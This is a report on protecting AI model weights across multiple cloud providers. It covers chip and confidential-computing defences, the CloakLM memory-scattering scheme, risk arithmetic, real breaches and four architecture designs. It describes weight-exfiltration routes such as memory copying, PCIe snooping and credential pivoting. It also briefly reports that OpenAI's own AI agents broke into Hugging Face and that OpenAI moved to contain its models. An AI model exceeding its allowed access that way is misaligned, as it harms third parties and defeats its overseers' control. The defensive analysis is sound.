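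The approved lists also need constant maintenance. An update to the serving program, the operating system or a chip's firmware can change the hashes, and the key service will reject the new version until the lab approves it. Because the three platforms update on different schedules, somebody facing an outage may be tempted to approve any version signed by the manufacturer, which would also allow old versions with known flaws.

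### What the SL5 draft asks of the chip

The SL5 Task Force's draft judges accelerators by a higher standard, since it assumes that the attacker may control the host and physically attack the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself without help from the rest of the server:

- It has a built-in identity and stores its keys where the host can't read them.
- It decides for itself which memory the host may access.
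- It encrypts all traffic with other accelerators.
- It runs only signed code, including the small programs that carry out each step of a model's arithmetic.
- It resists or detects tampering wherever weights are unencrypted, including the computing cores, and may erase them in response.

NVIDIA's Blackwell meets only some of these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, its memory isolation and its checks on code depend on the protected environment in the main processor. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's design could therefore expose weights on the GPU even if NVIDIA's chip worked perfectly. NVIDIA's threat model includes basic physical attacks but, like those of other commercial designs, excludes the most sophisticated ones, so the paper's claim that commercial designs exclude physical attacks is too broad.

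They also find that current designs can't stop a compromised host from arranging permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. For example, copying a block of memory and returning a result may each be harmless but together send out part of the model. The draft suggests having the chip's firmware verify the sequence of operations. A lab could also combine many operations into a few larger ones and check that these can't leak anything in any order. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would make the software more complex.

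Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for a different family of AI chips, shows that an accelerator can control its own memory and verify the sequence of operations without trusting the main processor. Turning such a design into a commercial chip takes years, so Thiergart and colleagues urge labs to approach manufacturers while they are still planning new hardware.

### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues propose a software defense that works on existing GPUs. It is meant to stop attackers who can copy a GPU's memory or record traffic on PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the main processor, but who don't control the software serving the model. Serving software normally loads a model's layers in order and puts each in one continuous stretch of memory. An attacker with a raw copy can use this layout to work out where each weight belongs in the model.

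CloakLM disrupts this by loading the layers in random order, scattering the weights across physical memory in 2 MB pages, and filling spare capacity on the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it. The serving software keeps a map of the pages, so the model gives the same answers as before.

The researchers used an existing attack to copy GPU memory, then tried to reassemble the model. They knew its architecture and had one correct answer to check their attempts against. They recovered up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but with it they could not recover models as small as 64 MB in the same time. The extra traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

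The measured overhead was low. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and repeating it about every 1,500 steps did not measurably slow the model's answers. The extra traffic added about nine seconds to loading a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. If that trend continued, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, unless the lab loaded parts of it in parallel. That delay would be a serious drawback during an outage.

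CloakLM does not encrypt anything, and all the weights are still in the memory that the thief copies. In their test, Jain and colleagues tried different orders of the pages until one worked. A more skilled attacker might find the right order faster by using statistical patterns in the weights, and the researchers concede that attackers may eventually get around the defense. They tested no model larger than 30 billion parameters, and they used L40S GPUs. For the attack that records PCIe traffic, they simulated the recording device and used a small network, of a type used for images, that sorts inputs into two classes, so that result is weak evidence about a frontier model.

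The larger limitation is that CloakLM depends on a trustworthy host operating system, hypervisor and firmware, and a cloud provider usually controls at least some of these. Anyone who can read the page map can reassemble the model. CloakLM could make theft harder for a technician with a recording device or an intruder on a neighboring machine. It can't replace confidential computing as a defense against an owner who controls the host, but a lab could combine the two, since confidential computing leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted.

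### Progress since 2024

In 2024, RAND called confidential computing promising but not ready for production use with AI accelerators. It is now ready for some production uses. NVIDIA's newer GPUs encrypt traffic among eight chips with a modest loss of speed, Cohere has built a serving product on the technology, and Google uses its own version for Gemini. A lab that can get a suitable eight-GPU server can now keep a large model from a curious administrator or an intruder on the host.

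RAND's conditions for its highest security levels are harder to meet. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, these conditions include audited and signed code, keys created and stored inside the enclave, and protection against physical attacks. A lab can do much of the work on the first two itself, but only chip makers can supply the physical protection. The NVIDIA systems described here also don't protect training across many racks. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time for labs to deploy them by 2028 or 2029.

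## Is a lab only as secure as its weakest provider?

Providers protect weights to different degrees, so a lab that uses several will have some copies that are easier to steal than others. Many people conclude that the lab is only as secure as its weakest provider. The argument goes like this:

1. A thief needs only one full copy of the weights.
2. The thief can choose which provider to attack.
3. So strong protection at the other providers does nothing to stop a theft from the weakest one.

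RAND relied on similar reasoning when it warned that less secure extra copies of the weights can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. The argument is mostly right about where a lab should spend its next dollar, but it understates the lab's risk.

### The arithmetic

Let p1, p2, … pn be the chances that someone steals a full copy from each of n providers in a given year. The chance P that the lab loses its weights to at least one thief that year lies between two limits:

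largest of p1 … pn ≤ P ≤ p1 + p2 + … + pn

P, the chance that the lab's weights are stolen in a given year, can't be lower than the chance of theft from the riskiest provider, because a theft from that provider is a theft from the lab. It can't be higher than the sum of the providers' chances, because adding them counts a year with thefts from two providers twice. If the risks are independent, P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn), where p1 to pn are the chances for each provider.

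Suppose, for illustration, that a lab uses three providers with a 1% annual risk of weight theft each and one with a 5% risk. The lab's total risk is at least 5% and at most 8%. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without a theft is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 92.2%, so the total risk is about 7.8%. The table shows how changing providers or improving their security would affect the total.

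| Change | Yearly chance of theft |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.8% |
| Drop one of the strong providers | 6.9% |
| Remove all risk at the three strong providers | 5.0% |
| Reduce the weak provider's risk to 1% | 3.9% |
| Drop the weak provider | 3.0% |

Bringing the weak provider up to the standard of the others reduces the lab's risk more than making the other three perfect. But the lab's total risk is then still 3.9%, almost four times the risk at any one provider. The saying is therefore most misleading for a lab whose providers are all equally good.

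The formula also treats each provider's risk as fixed, which it may not be. If the lab adds a fifth provider without hiring more security staff, the same people have to watch five control planes, and the risk at the first four may rise.

### Copies that are worth less to a thief

The first premise holds only if every provider has a copy worth stealing. A lab could instead run an older model at the weak provider and keep its best unreleased model at one of the strong ones. It would still have a 7.8% chance of losing some model, but only a 1% chance of losing its best one. A lab should calculate the risk separately for each model, counting only the providers that hold it. Placing models this way does less to protect the lab's main product, which usually has to run wherever the lab can find chips.

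A stolen copy of the weights may also be useless without the decryption key. Suppose the weak provider stores only an encrypted backup and the lab keeps the key elsewhere. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting the file and, independently, a 1% chance of getting the key, the thief has a 0.05% chance of getting both.

Encryption protects data much less if the provider's own systems can decrypt it. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) describes an intrusion in October at Northflank, a company that hosts other companies' programs. Northflank told its customers to assume the attackers had decrypted all their environment variables, which are program settings that often include passwords and keys. A provider that serves the model has the same weakness unless confidential computing prevents it from obtaining the key that decrypts the weights.

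### What the thief knows

Labs don't publish their security configurations, so a thief may not know which provider is weakest. Suppose a lab uses four providers, and a thief makes one attempt that would succeed 5% of the time at the weakest and 1% of the time at each of the others. Having to pick a provider at random lowers the thief's chance of success from 5% to 2%. Secrecy therefore has some value, but not against a state patient enough to try all four providers.

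Many criminals collect stolen logins in bulk and use whichever ones work. They tend to end up at the most careless companies even though they don't select a provider.

Attackers also switch targets when one route closes. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, argue that Anthropic's efforts against distillation have turned GPU clouds and companies that run models for others into targets. If they are right, a lab that makes one route harder for attackers can increase the risk at its providers, even if nothing changes at the providers themselves.

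### Weaknesses that all the providers share

The argument also treats the providers as separate targets, but a lab's staff, build system and software tools usually have access to several of them. Two such tools are HashiCorp's Terraform, which sets up machines and permissions at many clouds, and Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk* warned that stolen credentials could let an attacker sign and publish HashiCorp's software. Nobody had found a malicious release at the time. If a lab had installed one, the attacker might have gained access to all its clouds.

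Clouds also depend on some of the same cryptography. Many of the tokens that programs use to log in from one cloud to another carry RSA signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. Nanos and colleagues report in a newsletter that the engineer Steve Weis used Claude and about 2,000 H100 GPUs to factor RSA-896, a test number of 896 bits. Real tokens generally use 2,048-bit keys, which are far harder to break, and the newsletter had only rumors about those. Anyone who could break 2,048-bit keys could forge logins to every cloud that relies on them.

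A shared weakness usually adds to the risk at every provider, which raises the lab's total risk. If the risk at each provider stayed the same, linking the risks would instead lower the total from 7.8% toward 5%, because a year in which a thief steals the weights from all four providers is still only one bad year. If the lab in the example also has a 10% chance of losing its weights through its own build system, its total risk rises to 17%. Moving everything to a single provider with a 1% risk would still leave it at 10.9%. The build system is this lab's weakest point, and fixing it would help more than dropping providers.

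### Sabotage, outages and coercion

Spreading the weights across providers makes theft more likely, but it can protect the lab against other kinds of harm. RAND limited its 2024 study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It noted that protecting a model's integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and availability also matters, but studied neither. RAND therefore didn't consider the benefits to integrity or availability when it advised keeping copies in few places.

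| Threat | What has to go wrong | Effect of adding a provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | A thief gets one full copy | Raises the risk |
| Altered weights | An attacker changes one running copy | More places to attack, but fewer users affected each time |
| Destroyed weights | An attacker deletes every copy | Lowers the risk |
| Total outage | Every provider fails at once | Lowers the risk |
| Coercion by a supplier | The lab can't manage without that supplier | Lowers the risk if the others have machines to spare |

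An attacker who secretly changes the weights at one provider affects only the users whose requests go there. The lab can also catch the change by sending the same test questions to every provider and comparing the answers. If the attacker alters the model during training, however, the lab sends the altered weights to every provider, so all users are affected and comparing the answers doesn't reveal the change.

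To destroy a lab's weights, an attacker has to reach every copy, whereas stealing them requires reaching only one. The intruders who broke into a company through its build system in 2025 shut down its production machines and databases at AWS. A lab in that position could recover from a backup at another provider, as long as the stolen login didn't also work there.

Adding a second provider greatly reduces the time a lab is completely offline. If two providers are each down for nine hours a year at unrelated times, both will be down together for only about half a minute a year. But the second provider needs spare machines to take over when the first fails. If four providers each handle a quarter of the requests and one fails, the other three need a third more capacity. Labs that are short of chips would probably have to slow down or refuse some requests.

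A supplier can also put pressure on a lab by threatening to raise prices or take machines away. A lab with one supplier might have to accept almost any demand, while a lab with five risks only part of its capacity. Anthropic benefits from having several suppliers because it and SpaceX will each soon be able to cancel their agreement on 90 days' notice. However, Anthropic buys most of its capacity more than a year ahead, so it could not quickly replace a large supplier. Having other suppliers also doesn't help if one threatens to leak the weights.

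Using several providers gives little protection against a government with power over all of them. AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX are all American companies. When the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw them from every cloud at once.

### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

The events at Fireworks AI in October 2026 are a recent test of these ideas. Fireworks runs and trains AI models for more than 10,000 customers, partly on machines rented from other companies. Cursor used Fireworks to generate training attempts for Composer 2.

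On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first bulletin, the company said the intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs, which customers run to test their models (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). These variables included keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or requests.

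It revised this account on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete" could mean models still in training, in which case the intruder may have full copies of checkpoints, or only parts of the files, which usually can't be run.

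The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day, according to the bulletin, an intruder used that provider to reach the development machines and ran an unauthorized program on them, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and saw no successful attack on its customer-facing systems after 25 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

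Fireworks then replaced credentials, removed excess permissions and tightened its network security. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. Fireworks has not said how the intruder first got the internal credentials.

The second breach supports the weakest-provider argument and extends it to the companies that providers rent from. A customer who had carefully reviewed Fireworks could still lose data through a company that Fireworks rented from, and might not have known that this company had access to the data. A lab that applies the formula only to the providers it contracts with will therefore miss some of the places where its data can leak.

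### How far the damage spread

Cursor, Uber and Notion each traced an incident of their own to Fireworks, although no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. Cursor's went the furthest. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes these steps:

1. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from a storage bucket that the two companies shared.
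2. The bucket contained records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of them included credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. Those credentials opened some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and through them archived source code, customer support conversations and more credentials.
4. With one of these, the attacker placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server from which Cursor's users download extensions. They stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

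The key to the bucket could only read data, but that data contained further credentials, which the attacker used to distribute malicious software. If a lab shares logs or training data with a weak provider, credentials in that data could similarly give an attacker a route to the lab's weights, even if the provider has no copy of them.

Cursor and Fireworks had also used a shared bucket to send weight updates for Composer 2. Cursor has reported the theft of coding sessions but not of weights.

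At Uber, the attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's license data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. According to David, Uber's alerts never fired. The attacker read the data on 7 October, and Fireworks notified Uber two days later.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, waited longer. Fireworks told it on 2 November that attackers had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks a day later. Fireworks did not warn Notion until 6 November that the attackers might also have accessed customer data, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). The stolen files included AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. If the files had been model weights, the attackers could have been running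 the model for two weeks before its owner learned of the theft.

Having other places to run models helped the customers respond. Cursor moved all its inference traffic away from Fireworks, and Notion stopped using it to serve models. A company that relied entirely on Fireworks would have had to either stay with a provider it no longer trusted or shut down its service. But neither Cursor nor Notion could get back what the attacker had already copied.

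Fireworks linked the October activity to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models, a practice called LLMjacking. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) cites incidents, investigated by Google's Mandiant team, in which victims received fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. These criminals can sell a stolen login immediately but would need expensive hardware to make money from a frontier model's weights. The breaches are therefore better evidence of how criminals get into AI companies than of how hard they would try to steal weights.

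### Failures inside the largest clouds

A lab can't avoid such failures just by choosing a large provider. In 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The group forged login tokens with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. Microsoft intended the key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software made its business email service accept the tokens too.

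The customers could have done little to prevent this, because Microsoft's own system authenticated the intruders. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that Microsoft at the time sold only with its more expensive plans. In 2024, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that it still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

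ChaosDB was a flaw in Cosmos DB, a database service in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In August 2021, researchers at Wiz used a notebook feature in their own account to get into Microsoft's internal systems, where they could obtain keys to read, change and delete data in thousands of other customers' databases. Microsoft switched off the feature within two days, told customers to replace their keys, and said it had found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

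Researchers have found such flaws at other large clouds too. In 2022, Wiz reported that any customer of Oracle's cloud could attach certain disks belonging to another customer if they knew the disk's identifier. Such a flaw could expose weights that a lab had cached on a disk. The same year, the security company Orca reported a flaw in AWS Glue, a data-processing service, that could have given an attacker access to other customers' data. Oracle and AWS fixed the flaws quickly.

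Even perfect lab policies can fail in cases like these, because the flaw is in the system that enforces them. Keeping the decryption key elsewhere would still protect stored files, but not weights that a serving machine has already decrypted.

These incidents are a poor basis for ranking the providers. Researchers study the largest clouds most closely, so a small GPU cloud with no published flaws may just have been studied less. Microsoft's two incidents also involved email and databases, which a lab doesn't need for storing weights.

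### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

No one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's complete weights from a cloud provider. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two", citing reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French lab Mistral. In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

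In both cases, the weights leaked from outside the company that trained the model, and nobody had to break into the company's systems. These cases fit the weakest-provider argument better than any of the cloud breaches, although the weak points were users of the models rather than cloud providers.

A lab can't use the breaches at Fireworks and Microsoft to estimate how likely its weights are to be stolen. Emails, passwords and chat transcripts are small, while an intruder stealing a large model has to move a terabyte or more past whatever egress limits the lab has set. On the other hand, states want frontier weights more than they want most companies' data, and can put more effort into getting them.

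The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence of safety. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general after losing driver's license data, but a lab that lost its weights might have no duty to tell the public, and a state that stole them would have good reason to keep quiet. Even if every theft became public, five labs that each faced the 7.8% yearly risk from the example would together have about a one in five chance of going four years without a theft.

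## Four ways to arrange weights and access across providers

A lab that uses whatever chips it can get has limited choice of providers, but it can still control how much an intruder at one provider can reach. The intruder's reach depends on where the lab keeps its master copies of the weights, who can log in where, and whether a single build system installs software at every provider.

Suppose a lab trains on two clouds, AWS and Google Cloud, and serves on five: the same two plus Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave. It has a public model that runs at all five, and a more capable unreleased model that it is still training. It could arrange them in four basic ways:

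- Repeated structure: the lab builds the same environments at every provider and controls access to all of them through one central identity system.
- Home provider: one provider keeps the master copies, and the lab sends weights out to serving sites that have no way back in.
- Separate environments: each provider has its own administrators, and nobody can use a login from one to get into another.
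- Placement by sensitivity: the most capable or unreleased models stay with providers that meet a higher bar.

These four designs are this report's own simplification for comparing the options and don't come from any lab or security standard. A real lab would probably mix them. The table shows where the main pieces of the example go in each design, with AWS as the home provider.

| | Repeated structure | Home provider | Separate environments | Placement by sensitivity |
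| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Both models wherever chips are free | Masters at AWS, working copies elsewhere | Public model in all five, unreleased model in two | Unreleased model only at AWS and Google Cloud |
| Staff logins | One central directory | One for the sites, another for home | Five directories | One directory per tier |
| Build system | One | One, at home | Five | One per tier |
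| Keys | Each provider's key service, under central rules | A small account outside home | Inside each environment | One key service per tier |
| Logs | One central store | A small account outside home | Inside each environment | One store per tier |
| Who runs it | One cloud security team | A home team and a serving team | Five teams | One team per tier |

### Repeated structure

The lab creates the same environments at each provider, such as separate ones for research, serving and logs. Employees log in through the lab's own directory, which gives them matching permissions at all five providers. Programs use identity federation to access resources in other clouds. When an engineer leaves, the security team closes one account, which ends the engineer's access at every provider.

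The job scheduler can use any free chip, so few chips sit idle. But researchers test the unreleased model wherever there is room, so copies of it end up at all five providers. The environments are also less alike than they look, because the providers' policy systems can't all express the same rule.

Job descriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI fit this design best. OpenAI's *Senior Staff Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* describes a central team whose access systems protect model weights "across multiple cloud environments". OpenAI's *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* covers services that the whole company would share, including key management, proxies that control network traffic, and access brokers, which stand between staff and sensitive systems. Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Cloud Security* describes one team that builds the controls for weights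 in all the company's clouds.

Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an undated guide for people applying to its security teams, goes further by describing "a single control plane" for employees' access to clouds and other applications. The guide isn't on Anthropic's own website, so it is weaker evidence than the company's job listings. But an Anthropic job description reposted by the investor Index Ventures also mentions issuing credentials and authenticating workloads across several clouds.

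These documents are reasonable evidence that both labs centralize the people and tools that manage access. They don't show that the weights can be stored with any provider, because a central team could also manage access to weights kept with one home provider. Job descriptions also list what the company wants a new employee to build, which may not exist yet.

The labs disclose very little else. Neither has published which provider holds its master copies, how it divides its accounts, how many people can administer them, or whether one build system can install software everywhere. In 2024, before it spread its work across several large clouds, OpenAI shared more, describing research supercomputers built on Microsoft Azure and Kubernetes (McKay, in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*).

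Not all software companies keep these details secret. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, publishes its staff handbook. The handbook's *Identity Infrastructure Management* page describes how employees can request an AWS account or Google project and includes a rule against putting unrelated applications in the same one. A frontier lab has more reason to keep such details from attackers, but if it does, outsiders can't check whether its structure is sound.

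### Home provider

In the home-provider arrangement, the lab stores every master copy at AWS. When a model is ready, a release service at AWS encrypts the weights and pushes a copy to each serving site. The site's serving program gets the decryption key and loads the model. No program at the site has a login for the home environment or a network route to it.

Serving sites still have to send back key requests, logs and counts of running replicas, but the lab can direct this traffic to small separate accounts that hold no weights. The second training cloud is harder to cut off, since the lab wants checkpoints from there in the master store. A service at AWS can fetch them from Google Cloud, so nothing at Google Cloud needs a login at AWS. An intruder at Google Cloud could still plant malicious code in a checkpoint, so the lab should use a file format that holds only numbers and check each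 file before opening it.

The home provider becomes the most valuable target, because it has every model and any old checkpoints the lab has kept. If the home provider has an outage, the serving sites can keep running, but the lab can't send out a new release. The lab also has to trust one company with all its weights. Anthropic could eventually use one of its Anthropic Direct data centers as a home outside the big clouds, though partners would still run the building.

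The most detailed published example of a similar layout comes from outside the frontier labs. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, built a model by further training Alibaba's openly available Qwen. They divided the work among three clusters:

- The primary cluster, at the company's main cloud provider, runs the control plane, prepares data and manages files. The authoritative copy of every model and dataset is always in that cloud's storage.
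- The sandbox cluster, next to it, runs code that models have written during tests. It has no connection to the internet or to the company's internal systems.
- The GPU cluster, at a specialized provider, does only work that needs GPUs.

The company can replace the GPU provider without moving its master copies or rewriting its jobs. OpenAI once split its systems in a similar way to save money and get specialized hardware. In an early case study by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an OpenAI engineer said the company kept its Kubernetes control planes in Azure and the machines they managed in its own data center.

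Moving data out of the main cloud costs money, so Chen and colleagues put a cache inside the GPU cluster. A job looks up a model by name in a catalog. If the cluster has no copy, the system fetches one from the main cloud, and later jobs read that copy. Between February and August 2026, the cluster's jobs read 16,130 TB, but only 278.7 TB left the main cloud. They estimate that this saved more than $1.4 million in transfer fees compared with a hypothetical system in which every worker in every job downloads its own files. They note that the money would not necessarily have been spent otherwise.

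The cache would also let a lab set a much lower egress limit on its master store, a security benefit the paper doesn't discuss. Spread evenly over six months, 278.7 TB is about 140 Mbit/s, while 16.13 PB would be about 8 Gbit/s, though real transfers come in bursts. The catalog also records which copies each cluster holds, which is most of the information a location register needs.

However, the cache leaves full copies of the weights at the GPU provider. If the GPU cluster fetches the weights itself, it also needs a login for the main store, which an intruder in the cluster could use to reach that store. Chen and colleagues designed the system to save money and stay portable. Its weights would also be less valuable to a thief than a frontier lab's, since anyone can download its base model.

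The company's serving system shows that one-way connections are practical. It has 11 clusters in four parts of the world, at two cloud providers. Some requests from the US can use GPUs in other regions, but there is no connection in the other direction for data that has to stay where it is, so even a misconfigured program can't send that data to the wrong place. A lab could likewise leave out the connection from its serving sites to its master store.

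Serving sites may not need copies on disk either. Chen and colleagues found that loading almost a terabyte of weights often took 20 minutes or longer. They got most models to start in about five minutes by putting the weights in memory instead of on disk and using faster loading software.

A site can also serve a model without giving its customer access to the weights. Slack, the workplace messaging company, ran other companies' models on AWS in what it calls an escrow network. Slack could not read the weights, and its own data stayed private. This arrangement still depends on AWS, which runs the underlying service.

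### Separate environments

With separate environments, the lab runs its environment at each provider almost as if it were a separate company, with its own administrators, directory, build system, keys and logs. The lab can send weights as an encrypted file on a drive, or through neutral storage, where the local team collects them. The local team checks the signature and gets the decryption key by another route.

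Each environment also needs its own staff, with their own devices. If one engineer uses the same laptop to log in to all five, an intruder on the laptop can wait and collect every login. Duplicating staff and devices is the main reason the design is expensive.

All five environments still run the same serving software. If someone adds malicious code to it and all five teams build whatever they receive, having five build systems doesn't help. Each team has to review changes before accepting them, or at least check that another team has.

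Separation limits sabotage well, but an urgent security fix has to go through five teams, and the same attack tried at each provider may look like five unrelated incidents. The lab can reduce the second problem by sending copies of all logs one way to a central team that has no access to the environments.

No frontier lab has publicly described separating all its providers this strictly. Thomson Reuters fully separates only its sandbox, where the danger comes from code that a model has written. A lab could likewise strictly separate one or two environments and manage the rest together.

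### Placement by sensitivity

With placement by sensitivity, the lab sorts its models into tiers and sets the requirements a provider must meet to hold models from each tier. For the upper tier, the lab might require guardrail policies, a log of every read, and keys that the host can't use on its own. In the example, AWS and Google Cloud qualify and the other three do not. AWS and Google Cloud also serve the public model, so each has an environment for both tiers.

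The upper tier needs its own staff, build system and keys. Otherwise an engineer or tool from the ordinary tier could still reach the unreleased model, even if the provider's security is good.

OpenAI has endorsed the general idea, writing in a statement on security in its government partnerships that its protections "scale with the capabilities of our models". It took a similar approach to its research systems in August 2026. Its AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent permissions, and required its strictest safeguards for any work involving Astra or its cybersecurity models.

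Many jobs involving Astra stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to environments that met the new standard, and the company wrote that meeting it had "incurred great cost and delays" for its research. OpenAI mainly wanted to contain its own models rather than prevent theft of the weights, and it did not say which cloud providers met the standard. But a lab that raised its requirements for holding weights would face the same choice between pausing work and letting it continue in a less secure environment.

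The design works best before a model is released, because an upper-tier model may be at all five providers within a day of release.

The lab also has to classify weights rather than products, because a public product can share its weights with a restricted one, as Fable 5 does with Mythos 5.

### Three compromises

The table shows which models an intruder could steal from the example lab in three cases. In the first, the intruder takes over the account of an engineer who maintains the program that loads weights and can change it without approval. That engineer works on the serving sites under the home provider design, at one provider under separate environments, and on the ordinary tier under placement by sensitivity. In the second case, the intruder controls the build system for the public model's serving software. In the third, the intruder controls CoreWeave's control plane and can start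 programs in the lab's clusters there. All three cases assume that no other defense, such as an egress limit or confidential computing, stops the theft.

| Compromise | Repeated structure | Home provider | Separate environments | Placement by sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer's account | Both models | Public model | Public model; both at AWS or Google Cloud | Public model |
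| Build system | Both models | Both models | Public model; both at AWS or Google Cloud | Public model |
| CoreWeave's control plane | Both models | Public model | Public model | Public model |

The lab loses the public model in all 12 cases because all five providers run it. Rearranging logins and build systems can make this theft harder, but stopping an intruder who already controls a site that serves the model requires another kind of protection.

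The designs do differ in whether the intruder gets the unreleased model. With a repeated structure, the intruder always gets it. The break-in at CoreWeave could also spread to another cloud if the lab has set up that cloud to trust programs running at CoreWeave.

The home provider protects the unreleased model from the engineer's account and from CoreWeave, but not from a build system that installs software in the home environment. The lab could fix this by giving that environment a second build system or by requiring someone on the home team to approve each new version.

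With separate environments, the result depends on where the intruder gets in. Two of the five environments hold the unreleased model, so an intruder who entered one at random would have a 40% chance of finding it. An intruder who knew where the lab trained its models would start there.

Placement by sensitivity gives the best result in the table, but only because the upper tier has its own staff and build system. If both tiers shared staff and a build system, the intruder would get both models in the first two cases, and the better providers would help only in the third.

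With a repeated structure or a home provider, an intruder who controls the build system might be able to delete every copy of the weights the lab can reach, so the lab would need a backup that the build system can't access. If the lab uses separate environments, the same intruder could delete the copies in only one of them.

### What the designs cost

The table assumes staff cost $450,000 per person a year, a rough estimate based on published salaries. Anthropic offered $405,000 for the manager of its cloud security team, and OpenAI listed $347,000 to $510,000 for the identity job and $401,000 to $510,000 for the infrastructure job, not counting equity.

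It also assumes that a team needs eight people to run an environment day and night, and that a team working across several providers needs two more specialists for each provider. The home team and the five separate teams don't need these specialists, because each works with only one provider. These staffing numbers are illustrative, since no lab has published its own.

| Design | Administrators | Yearly pay | What delays a release | What leaves chips idle |
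| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated structure | 18 | $8.1 million | Installing one build at five providers | Very little |
| Home provider | 26 | $11.7 million | Sending weights to every site | Replicas waiting for weights |
| Separate environments | 40 | $18.0 million | The slowest of five teams | Jobs that can't move to another provider |
| Placement by sensitivity | 30 | $13.5 million | Deciding where the model may go | Free chips at providers that don't qualify |

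Separate environments can delay a release considerably. If each of five teams has a 90% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all five are ready on time is only 59%. The lab could release the model on the providers that are ready and add the others later.

Forty administrators would be a lot for a small developer. Thomson Reuters built its models with at most three dozen engineers and scientists. For a frontier lab, the difference in pay is tiny next to the cost of chips. Based on Downing's figures for the first half of 2026, leaving 1% of Anthropic's compute unused would cost about $178 million a year. Separate environments would cost about $10 million a year more in pay than a repeated structure. Even if that extra pay were ten times higher, it would be less than the cost of the idle chips.

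Besides money, a shortage of people with the right skills limits how many staff a lab can hire, and everyone it hires to administer weights is another possible insider threat. Each new way of selling a model also adds work. For example, Anthropic advertised for an engineer whose whole job would be to make its misuse filters run inside cloud partners' systems.

Safeguards require computing power as well as staff. OpenAI estimated that its new system for detecting bad behavior by powerful models took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A lab would have to set aside capacity for such a system in any environment where the strictest rules applied.

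### Combining the designs

The designs combine well when each covers a different part of the lab. The example lab could keep the unreleased model in an upper tier at AWS and Google Cloud, and give that tier its own staff and build system. A release service in the upper tier could push the public model to serving environments at all five providers, and those environments could not connect back. One central directory could manage staff accounts for the five serving environments. Each of the three compromises would then expose only the public model, and the arrangement would need about as many administrators as placement by sensitivity alone.

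A central identity system lets the lab shut out a stolen account everywhere at once, while separate directories stop an intruder who has taken over the central system. The lab can't fully have both protections for the same environment. A partial solution is a central system that can disable accounts at every provider but can't create them or add permissions. An intruder who controlled it could disrupt work by locking out the lab's staff, but couldn't use it to read the weights.

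### When the better providers run out of chips

The hardest conflict is between placement by sensitivity and the shortage of chips. Suppose AWS and Google Cloud can together run 700 replicas, and the other three providers can run 300. The lab wants to keep its newly released model at the two better providers for a few months. Customers need 400 replicas of the new model and 600 of the old one.

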